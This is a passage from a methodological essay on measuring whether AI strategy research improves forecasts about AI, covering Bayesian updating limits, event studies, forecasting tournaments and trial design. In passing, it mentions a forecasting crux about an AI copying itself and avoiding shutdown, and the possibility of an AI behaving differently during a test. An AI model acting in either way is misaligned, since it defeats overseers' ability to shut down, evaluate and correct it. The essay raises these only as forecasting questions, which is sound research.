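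A study should check whether members of the comparison group who know the research improve more than those who don't. To do this, it has to ask everyone on both dates what they have read. Researchers can also search participants' written reasons for arguments that first appeared in strategy papers. LEAP's first three waves produced over 460,000 words of experts' reasons. The engineers who had heard the arguments may already have been more curious, so the 0.05 estimate also depends on an assumption.

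Machine-learning researchers' views on risk may already show some spillover from strategists' arguments. The AI Impacts surveys ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. No product released in between showed that AI would do this, so strategists' arguments could have contributed. However, respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

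### People who join because of the evidence

Turnover can make research look effective when new AI models, rather than research, persuaded the newcomers. Suppose the sixty strategists of 2021 improve from 0.24 to 0.17, and sixty newcomers join with an average score of 0.11. The field's score in 2026 is still 0.14, as in the original example. But the 2021 strategists improved by 0.07, the same amount as the engineers, so the estimate for research falls from 0.03 to zero.

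The remedy is again to follow the same people, including those who change jobs or stop replying. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* does this for named forecasters, and shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. Dropouts distort comparisons in a similar way. If the half of the tournament's experts who left were less worried than those who stayed, the group would look more worried afterward even if no one who stayed had changed their mind.

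People who seek out strategy research also differ from others before they encounter it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who were asked a question about AI risk adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording and dates differed slightly, but most of that gap probably reflects who chose to come. Someone who surveyed the audience only after the event and compared them with the researchers could have wrongly attributed this gap of more than thirty points to the speakers.

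### Groups that would have diverged anyway

Strategists may improve faster than engineers for reasons unrelated to strategy research. They might make forecasts every week and get better with practice, or follow AI news more closely. An earlier round of forecasts would help show whether this is the case. If the strategists also gained 0.02 more than the engineers between 2016 and 2021, then some of the extra 0.03 they have gained since may be a continuation of that earlier difference. But strategy research already existed in 2016, so the earlier difference could also be an effect of research. The best earlier round would be from before the strategists entered the field, but few people have kept their forecasts from that time.

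It is easier to ask both groups about unrelated topics. Suppose they also answer forty questions about elections and energy prices, and the strategists improve by 0.05 while the engineers improve by 0.03. Research on AI strategy covers little about either topic, so the strategists' extra 0.02 probably comes from practice or general ability. Subtracting it from their extra 0.03 on the AI questions leaves 0.01 for the research. This would understate the research's effect if reading it had made people better forecasters in general, for example by teaching them to trust trend lines.

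## Reading the timing and size of changes in belief

Comparing forecasts from 2021 and 2026 leaves out everything that happened in between. If forecasters record their views more often, we can also see when they changed their minds and by how much each time.

In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith described a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. When a new model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who had not been worried about AI try it and become much more worried. This is reasonable if the model surprised them. But Carlsmith had expected language models to improve fast, and part of him was still surprised when he used the new ones. That April, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. Reading it made Carlsmith feel more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, even though a year earlier he would have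 thought it very likely that he would see something like this, and a friend had predicted something similar to him months before.

People who change their minds in this way are partly using information they already had. They would probably name the new model as their reason, so a ledger would record the change as revealed evidence even if they had learned little from the model. Bayes' rule limits how much they can have learned. If someone gave an event a probability of 90%, seeing it happen can multiply her credence in anything else by at most 1/0.9. Suppose she was 90% sure that a model as good as GPT-4 would appear by 2023, and its release raised her probability of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 20%. The release alone can justify an increase to at most about 11%. The other nine points must come from something else, such as unexpected details of the model's behaviour, other news, or arguments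 she had known for years without taking them seriously.

### How far to expect a belief to move

A coherent forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Carlsmith drew strict limits from this. If she is at 10% now, she can give at most a 50% chance to being at 20% later, because a higher chance would by itself bring the average above 10%. For the same reason, she can give at most a 10% chance to her probability growing tenfold. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in five million, but would move to 1% on seeing an impressive GPT-6, can give at most a one in 50,000 chance to seeing such a model. The limits also apply to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

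A rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind, though people sometimes conclude that she never can. Carlsmith showed this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A passenger in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign, and her risk will then rise to 10%. If she sees the sign, her risk will fall to zero. The average of these risks, weighted by their probabilities, is still 8%, but she should expect to become more worried.

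Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2070, and will probably be safe, is in much the same position as the boat passenger. She can expect to worry more as AGI approaches and less once it turns out well. But the passenger's estimate of the risk rises by only two percentage points. If it jumped to 50% when she saw no sign, something else would have to explain the jump.

Carlsmith checked his own record against these limits. In 2021 he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant systems by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the systems exist. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science and strategy, he expected to be more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. New evidence may have justified the change, but he thought the first number might also have been simply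 wrong. He warned people against defending a bad estimate just to look consistent.

We can't conclude from the numbers alone that he is incoherent, because a coherent forecaster can see up to a 50% chance that their probability will double. We need to examine many changes of belief to find out whether people update too much or too little.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that does not require knowing what the right belief was. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. A forecast's *uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A rational person changes her mind because she is learning something, so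 on average she should also become more certain.

Suppose a forecaster gives these four probabilities, a year apart, that AI will do most office work by 2035:

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | | 0.0900 |
| 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.1600 |
| 0.40 | 0.0400 | 0.2400 |

Her movement is 0.065. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.24, a reduction of −0.15. Her movement therefore exceeds the reduction in her uncertainty by 0.065 − (−0.15) = 0.215, whereas a Bayesian's excess would be zero on average.

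The proof shows what the excess measures. For a single change from p to r, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to

(2p − 1)(p − r)

A Bayesian whose forecast is p expects her later forecast r to equal p on average, so the expected excess is zero. In any particular case, the excess is positive if the forecast moves in the direction of 50% and negative if it moves away. Anyone who once thought advanced AI unlikely and now thinks it quite possible will therefore have a positive excess, however well she reasoned.

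A single path can't show that a forecaster overreacted, because other paths may balance it. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of four unrelated events. She later raises one probability to 40% and lowers the other three to zero, so her average is still 10%. The rise has an excess of 0.24 and each fall has an excess of −0.08, which add up to zero. If we looked only at the event that became more likely, we would wrongly conclude that she had overreacted. This mistake is easy to make with views about AI, because people write about the technology that surprised them and not about the ones they rightly stopped expecting.

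A single path is suspicious on its own only if it has an extreme amount of movement. For a question that starts at 10% and eventually resolves, Augenblick and Rabin would reject rational updating at the 5% level only if total movement exceeded 1.64. The path in the table would reach only 0.425 even if AI did do most office work by 2035. No single path can have suspiciously little movement. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before the election. Each quiet day raises his chances slightly, and the squares of these tiny changes add up to almost nothing. A steady rise in someone's worry about AI could be just as rational.

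An average over many independent paths is more informative. If movement is too high, forecasters may be overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before. If it is too low, they may be underreacting or clinging to their first impression. But the test needs a lot of data. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of people who moderately overreact, it detected the overreaction 23% of the time with 30 paths and 62% with 100.

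AI questions can't easily supply 100 independent paths because many of them, like the tournament's four AI outcomes, depend on the same new models. If a hundred AI questions contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the test would probably miss the same overreaction. With ten paths in the simulations, it detected that overreaction only 10% of the time and wrongly rejected rational updating about 6% of the time.

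Augenblick and Rabin had more varied data. They studied 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty could justify. Random errors in the reported numbers would add movement, but only implausibly large errors could explain this much. Moving too much also seemed to be a stable trait, because people who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second. An algorithm that forecast baseball games during play had about 7% too little movement. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had about 5% too much, or 1% with very small trades excluded.

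Forecasters may also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If it holds for AI, someone who follows every benchmark result may change her beliefs too much in an ordinary month and too little when a model like GPT-4 appears. These errors could cancel out and make her average change look normal.

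A forecaster can pass the test without using all the arguments available to her. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who ignores a piece of information can still satisfy their equation, because her forecasts look like those of a rational person who never received it. A forecaster who has never read a strategy paper could therefore pass. The test measures how well people handle the information they take in, which is only part of what strategy research is meant to improve.

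### Did the model or the report move the forecast?

An *event study* tests whether a forecast or price moved around a particular kind of event. To compare the influence of new models and strategy research, an analyst would run one study on model releases and another on strategy reports.

Before looking at the forecasts, an analyst would write down a rule for choosing events and list their dates. Otherwise she might remember only the releases that came just before a large change. She would then choose a window around each date, long enough to include early reactions to leaks and late reactions from slow readers, but short enough to exclude other news. She would compare the changes inside these windows with changes around randomly chosen dates, or with a control series that the events should not affect, such as forecasts about fusion power.

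Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system shows how difficult this is. The question requires a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and control a robot. The median was April 2033 in a copy of the page saved on 26 February 2026 by Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI, and September 2032 in a copy the site saved on 15 March. Metaculus listed 8 November 2030 in the second half of the year, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

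The median moved seven months earlier in 17 days, but it is hard to infer a cause from the timing because there is nearly always a candidate nearby. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) lists 16 dates in 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, and 341 days of that year were within three weeks of at least one of them. *AI 2027*, for example, came out nine days after Google's Gemini 2.5 and eleven days before OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If forecasts moved that April, we couldn't tell from the timing whether readers were responding to the scenario or to the models.

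The medians have also moved later at times. Andrews and Farboodi examined the general-AI question in a window of 15 trading days on each side of 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The median moved earlier for 17 of the releases and later for 13. For a separate Metaculus question about a weaker form of general AI, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. By the second half of 2026, that median had moved later, to September 2027.

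A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later simply because time passes, without any bad news about AI progress. Suppose she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the twenty years from 2026 to 2045. Her median is the end of 2035. If 2026 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, she should spread her probability evenly over the remaining nineteen years, which moves her median to the middle of 2036. A release during 2026 could therefore appear to have pushed her median later even if she learned nothing from it.

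Tracking the probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date is better. In this example, her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 falls from 50% to 47% if 2026 passes without AGI but rises to 100% if AGI arrives that year, so the average change is zero. Movement in her expected date is also harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin proved that we can't call any amount of movement in a forecaster's expected value for a quantity suspicious unless we know how uncertain she is about it.

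Andrews and Farboodi present some evidence that the choice of question matters. Around the 13 releases after which the median moved later, other forecasts, such as the chance of human-level AI before 2040, still tended to shift towards faster progress. They suggest that the questions capture different kinds of capability, but the passage of time may also have contributed.

### Bond yields around model releases

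Andrews and Farboodi mainly studied the bond market, where prices change daily and investors lose money if they are wrong. In the simplest theory, interest rates rise when investors expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone, because either belief gives them less reason to save. Greater uncertainty about the future lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

The researchers chose the four companies because they consistently ranked high on a public leaderboard of language models. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed in the 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each of the 30 releases. Because many windows overlapped, they used a regression that allowed one day to belong to several of them. They then drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year, to see how often chance would produce changes as large.

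Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, changes this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which the Metaculus median moved earlier. For those releases, the corrected probabilities were 0.7% and 4%. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

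The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release. This could be because some people had early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Evidence about a model can therefore reach the people who matter before the company releases it.

The pattern did not depend on any single release, though it lost statistical significance when the researchers left out some combinations of two or three. Leaving out releases is a sensible check because one of the dates, 14 March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. According to MIT Sloan, the study originally used a different list, with 15 release dates from five companies. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek to the current list, which makes it less likely that the choice of companies produced the effect.

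The change in investors' beliefs is harder to infer. In the researchers' simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (human extinction or a world in which nobody lacks anything) by about 0.1 points. If these effects added up over 30 releases, investors would have cut their forecast of annual growth by about 1.5 points or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 3 points. Both cuts seem too large, especially as the falls came mainly after releases that forecasters took as signs of faster progress.

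Other explanations do not require investors to have become more pessimistic about growth. AI may shift wealth to people who save more of it, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the study's title question with "No", while Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously. Andrews and Farboodi report that a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found yields falling around releases of closed models but rising around releases of models that anyone can download. The timing is good evidence that investors responded to something around the releases, but it doesn't show what they concluded or whether any argument about AI helped them conclude it.

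### Why arguments leave a fainter trace

An event study will tend to underestimate the effect of strategy research, because arguments spread more slowly than news of a product. Suppose a report persuades 2% of forecasters each month for two years, and each of them moves their date for AGI five years earlier. By the end, the average date has moved by 2.4 years. But in any six-week window it moves by less than two months, and the Metaculus median moved about four times as far in 17 days. An analyst who looked only at six weeks of forecasts would probably find no effect, even though the report eventually changed almost half of the forecasters' minds.

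The opposite error can occur when a report responds to a new model. If forecasts moved in the week after Redwood Research's post about timelines after GPT-5, the model could have caused both the post and the movement. Reports with a fixed schedule, such as annual reviews, are safer to study because their dates don't depend on a particular release. Even so, readers of an annual review may be catching up on the year's models as well as its arguments.

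Turnover among forecasters can also look like a reaction to a model release. In 2026 the number of people who had forecast on Metaculus's general-AI question rose from about 1,800 to about 1,900. A famous new model may attract people who already expected AGI soon.

Dated forecasts from the same people over time can show who learned early. Suppose one group reads an essay in 2020 and raises its probability of useful chatbots by 2025 from 10% to 30%, then to 35% when a company demonstrates a promising prototype. Another group does not read the essay and stays at 10% until the prototype appears, then jumps to 35%. The first group had less left to learn from the prototype. If research works well, its readers should change their forecasts less than other people do when the evidence arrives, so a study that looked only at reactions to releases would miss the research's main benefit.

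Timing is much less informative about people who read the essay but changed their minds only after the prototype. Suppose two of them stayed at 10% for two years and then moved to 35% in the same week. One had forgotten the essay and would have reacted the same way without it. The other understood what the prototype implied only because she remembered the essay's argument. Their forecasts are identical on every date, so we can't tell from the forecasts alone which of them needed the essay.

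## Experiments that hold the evidence fixed

An experiment can show whether an essay improves forecasts across a large group, though it can't show which of two people needed the essay to understand a prototype. Dated forecasts can't show that either if both people changed their minds in the same week. Suppose a researcher recruits 400 people and randomly picks 200 of them to read the essay. This makes the two groups similar in curiosity, forecasting practice and even traits that nobody thought to measure. If both groups then forecast the same questions on the same day, the same facts are available to both. Any difference in accuracy too large to be luck must come from the essay.

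The two groups may still have different facts in mind, because the essay may contain figures its readers had never seen or mention a chart that they then look up. Random assignment holds fixed the evidence available to both groups, but people still differ in what they find. The essay's readers may therefore be more accurate because they reason better or because they search better.

### The Good Judgment Project

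The best-known experiments of this kind were about world politics. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament for research groups. One group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and built experiments into its entry. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of these volunteers made about 199 events over two years.

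*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the design. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions, which combined three training options with three ways of working. People either had no training, practised imagining alternative futures, or took a course on probability. In the probability course, they learned to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes. People then worked alone, worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or joined teams of up to 25 who could exchange news and criticism on a website. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets.

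Both training and teams made forecasts more accurate. The probability course helped more than the scenario course, and its benefit lasted the whole forecasting season, about eight months. The effects of training and teams remained after Mellers and colleagues controlled for when people forecast and how often they updated, so later forecasts and more frequent updates do not fully explain the improvement.

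The researchers did not randomise the project's third method, selection. At the end of each year they named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. The first 60 beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year. But the researchers had chosen them for their performance, so their advantage could have come from talent, working with one another or effort. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. We therefore can't tell from their success how much an average forecaster would gain by joining an elite team.

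The randomised comparisons had flaws too. Team members also had lessons in explaining their forecasts and criticising each other constructively, so the measured effect of teams includes the effect of those lessons. In the second year, some people in the "untrained" group had taken the scenario course the year before, which would make the probability course look less useful than it was.

Such an experiment needs many questions because a well-reasoned forecast can score badly on any one of them. In September 2011, for example, the researchers asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which was how often such clashes had happened in the past, and sensibly lowered their estimates as quiet months went by. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer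 to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, although the teams did better overall.

### Bias, information and noise

Training and teams could each improve forecasts in several ways. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a statistical model, BIN, to tell these ways apart. In the model, *bias* is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. *Information* is the part of the variation in a forecaster's probabilities across questions that tracks what happens, and *noise* is the part that doesn't.

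They illustrate these terms with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. The scores in the last column follow from their description:

| What the forecaster knows or believes | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | Always 0.25 | 0.19 |
| The coin is fair, and she sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.13 |
| The coin lands heads 60% of the time (false) | Always 0.36 | 0.20 |
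| The coin is fair, and she mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 |

The second and fourth forecasters give the same two answers equally often, so we have to compare their forecasts with the outcomes over many rounds to tell which one has information and which has only noise.

For real events, the model imagines adding up all the signals that bear on an event, past and future, some pointing towards it and some against. The event happens if the total, Z*, is above zero. The forecaster has her own reading of the signals, Z, which may leave some out and include irrelevant ones. Then

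bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The covariance measures how much the two move together. Z* is scaled to have a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0 for someone who has picked up no signals to 1 for someone who knows everything. The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

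Satopää and colleagues applied this to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They used Shapley averaging to divide each improvement, and expressed each part as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score:

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
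| Superforecasters against trained teams (not randomised) | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training helped almost entirely by reducing noise, which fell from 0.91 to 0.70, while the estimate for information was 0.34 with or without training. Working in teams improved all three components. Together, those three improvements predict a drop of about 18% in the score, but the actual score fell by roughly a quarter, so the model doesn't fully account for the improvement.

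This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen. They suspect that the training gave people a finer sense of probabilities, such as that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 but 90% means only 9 to 1. They warn that this explanation may partly reflect hindsight.

Strategy research could help in the same way, by making people's estimates more consistent. Cotra said that in 2020 she would have given different numbers on different days. A reader who works through a long report on timelines may become more consistent because she has spent an hour thinking about the question, even if the report's main argument is wrong. This still counts as improved reasoning, but it would be a mistake to attribute the improvement to the argument.

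Averaging people's forecasts has a similar effect. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) reports that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. If one study scores individual strategists in 2020 and another scores their average forecast in 2026, the field can seem to have learned a lot even if no individual strategist has. Experiments should therefore combine forecasts the same way for every group.

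### What "information" means in the model

Individuals and teams forecast the same events, 30 days before the outcome, with the same news available. The teams extracted more from that news, partly because members sent each other articles. A fact in a teammate's article may be new to the person who receives it even if it has been public for weeks. So although the table could be read as showing that teams gained partly from new evidence, they did not gain from newly revealed facts.

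But the model alone can't separate this kind of gain from the effect of revealed evidence. In a small laboratory study, Satopää and colleagues asked people to predict how computer programs would play a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. One group saw about twice as many rounds of play as the control group. The researchers randomly reversed a few of the moves that another group saw. In the model's estimates, the extra rounds increased information and the reversed moves increased noise. An increase in information therefore reflects skill at finding and using evidence only when an experiment gives both groups the same opportunities. Anyone who applied the model to AI forecasts from 2020 and 2026 would find that information had increased, but wouldn't know how much of the increase came from ChatGPT.

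The model also needs many resolved questions that are largely independent of one another, which AI strategy can rarely supply. Each comparison in the tournament used 87 to 191 yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. They covered topics as different as bond yields, Ebola and Arctic sea ice, and the average correlation between people's forecasts on different questions was only 0.12. By contrast, AI questions that resolve within six months mostly depend on the same few AI models. Satopää and colleagues point out that dependence between questions reduces the effective sample size, and they tested their method only with mild to moderate dependence.

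The definition of bias is also hard to apply to AI. The researchers arranged the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which makes bias a tendency to expect too much or too little change. But in AI the status quo is unclear. If a test score has risen every quarter for three years, "no change" could mean that it stays where it is or that it keeps rising. A forecaster could be biased upward by one definition and downward by the other.

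### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

The experiment closest to AI strategy had no random assignment and studied a question that won't resolve until 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. This one had eleven participants who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them.

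They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The median probabilities of catastrophe were:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Measured in percentage points, the gap closed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. Measured in bits, it closed by only about 8%, from 8.4 to 7.7. It is hard to credit the arguments for this, because many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they heard in the project. There was also no third group that made the same forecasts but skipped the discussions, so we can't tell whether the concerned group would have moved to 20% anyway.

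Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had blamed slow comment threads for the failure to persuade. That excuse does not apply to this project. Rosenberg and colleagues report that its participants argued on video calls as well as in writing, and that each group could summarise the other's case well. A reader of the post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the point that opened that group's own summary, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

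Participants also looked for *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. One of the best cruxes was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or roughly 5%. At that rate, halving the gap would take about thirteen equally good and independent questions. The actual questions are probably correlated, so it would take more than thirteen.

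New evidence by 2030 may therefore do little to settle the argument, even if everyone reasons well about it. The two groups already agreed about much of what it would show. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

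The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of the dangers those arguments described. If such a demonstration changes their minds, a study should credit both the demonstration and the older argument, because they will need the argument to understand what the demonstration shows. Participants said another informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. They may be sensibly deferring to people who have looked into the matter, or following fashion.

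One person who replied to the post thought the sceptics' response was strong evidence against the arguments. They reasoned that a long, complicated case that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough, especially when its supporters would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply a theory, whereas a sceptic can simply point out that it has never happened. The first objection would be stronger if the superforecasters' records covered questions like this one, but they earned those records on events that resolved within months. Failing to persuade good forecasters is a reason to doubt an argument, but the experiment measured only how much people's views changed, so it can't show which group would have become more accurate by changing its view.

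Small changes in belief seem to be common when opponents collaborate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, of the scholars who answered a question about whether beliefs had shifted in their own collaborations, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many felt they had learned when each theory applied, which a change in a single probability would not capture.

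### Designing the missing trial

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to read AI strategy research and then scored their forecasts against what happened. The Harvard event mentioned earlier recorded an audience's views before and after. An AI Impacts survey came closer to testing the arguments. According to Pulse Augur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, about 570 people read arguments about AI risk. When counterarguments were included, people lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise their estimates, and the average increase was 1.3%. The size of the change also depended on whether people typed their answer, moved a slider or pressed a button. Both projects measured views on existential risk, so neither can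 show whether anyone became more accurate.

A better trial would have three groups, or *arms*. One would read a strategy report, one would read a factual digest of the same length, and one would read nothing. The digest would contain every fact in the report but none of its argument. On the same day, all three would answer forty questions about AI that resolve over the next two years. Suppose their Brier scores turned out to be:

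| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Factual digest | 0.19 |
| Strategy report | 0.17 |

The facts would have improved forecasts by 0.01 and the argument by a further 0.02. Without the digest, we would know only that the report improved forecasts by 0.03, and some of that might come from its figures or from spending an hour thinking about AI, which the digest readers would also do.

The digest would be the hardest part to write, because the choice of facts can itself persuade readers. If it lists ten tests on which AI improved quickly and none on which it stalled, readers will conclude that AI is improving quickly. One safeguard is to have someone compile the digest from the report's data and references without seeing its conclusions. The report should also be unpublished, or people in the other arms may read it.

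After a year, everyone should answer the still-open questions again. By then, participants in all three arms will have seen new models. If the report's readers improve more between the two rounds than the digest's readers do, the report probably helped them understand the new evidence. Forecasts alone could not show this about the two people who had both read the essay. The trial would estimate how much the report helped its readers on average, but it would not identify which of them needed it.

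Choosing good questions takes research of its own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters that produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts, which show how much each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A trial could take the most informative questions from such a list and keep only those that resolve within two years. It should also include some questions where the report implies slower progress than most people expect, so that a general leaning towards fast progress isn't mistaken for understanding.

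### How many people it would take

A difference of 0.02 is a reasonable target. Training achieved about that much in the Good Judgment Project. The difference is small, since someone who gives a 50% chance to an event that happens scores 0.25, and would score 0.23 by giving it 52%.

Suppose people's average scores over the forty questions have a standard deviation of 0.06 within each arm. The standard formula for comparing two arms is

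people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting a real effect of the stated size. Here the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 9 = 141 people per arm, or 423 in all. Detecting the smaller effect of the facts, 0.01, would take four times as many people.

Several practical problems change the number:

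| Circumstance | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Everyone reads the material and finishes | 141 |
| 19% drop out, as the tournament's superforecasters did | 174 |
| Only 70% of those given the report read it | 288 |
| Correlated questions raise the standard deviation to 0.09 | 318 |
| Everyone also forecasts before reading, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.7 | 72 |

The third row is larger than one might expect because researchers have to count everyone they assigned to the report, including those who never opened it. People who choose to finish a long report are probably more diligent than those who don't, so comparing only the finishers would undo the random assignment. If 30% don't read the report, an effect of 0.02 on readers averages 0.014 across everyone assigned to it.

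Correlated questions raise the standard deviation of people's scores because each person's errors no longer cancel out. If all forty questions depend on how fast AI improves, someone who expects fast progress will get most of them right or most of them wrong. The number of people needed rises with the square of the standard deviation.

The last row shows the easiest improvement. A forecast made before reading shows who was already good at forecasting, and subtracting this from the comparison removes about half of the variation. However, people who have already written down 20% may be reluctant to change it, so a researcher could ask for the first forecasts on similar questions instead.

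More people can't make up for too few independent questions, as in the comparison of strategists with engineers. If the report's benefit varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.06, an effect of 0.02 is at best 2.1 standard errors above zero with forty independent questions. It is only about one standard error above zero if the forty contain as much information as ten independent ones. A trial with 141 people per arm could then find a clear difference on these questions, but it would be poor evidence that the report would help with others.

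One report is also a small sample of strategy research. A funder who wants to know whether the field's work is useful could list every report from the past year, draw ten at random, and give each to a tenth of the first arm, with a separate digest written for each report. This would measure how useful the average report is, although most of the value may come from one exceptional report that the draw would probably miss.

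### What it would miss

A two-year trial is too short to test some ideas. The flattery essay from 2014 would have shown no effect in a trial that ended in 2016, because its argument became persuasive only when chatbots began to flatter people. A longer trial would lose more participants, and those in the other arms would gradually hear the same ideas elsewhere. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* describes the same trade-off in research on teaching. Long courses such as a degree in statistics are realistic, but researchers have usually studied them without random assignment, so their effects are hard to determine. A weekend course on AI strategy would be a practical compromise, since a researcher could assign places randomly if too many people applied.

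The trial would also miss research that changes which questions people ask. All three arms get the same forty questions, which may raise issues that participants would otherwise have learned about only from strategy research. For example, a legislator who had never considered that an AI might behave differently during a test would learn of the possibility from the question. To measure this effect of the research, the researcher could first ask participants to list the ten things they would most like to know about AI, and have independent judges rate the lists before anyone sees the forty questions. The judges might favour questions that are already fashionable, so they should not know which arm wrote which list.

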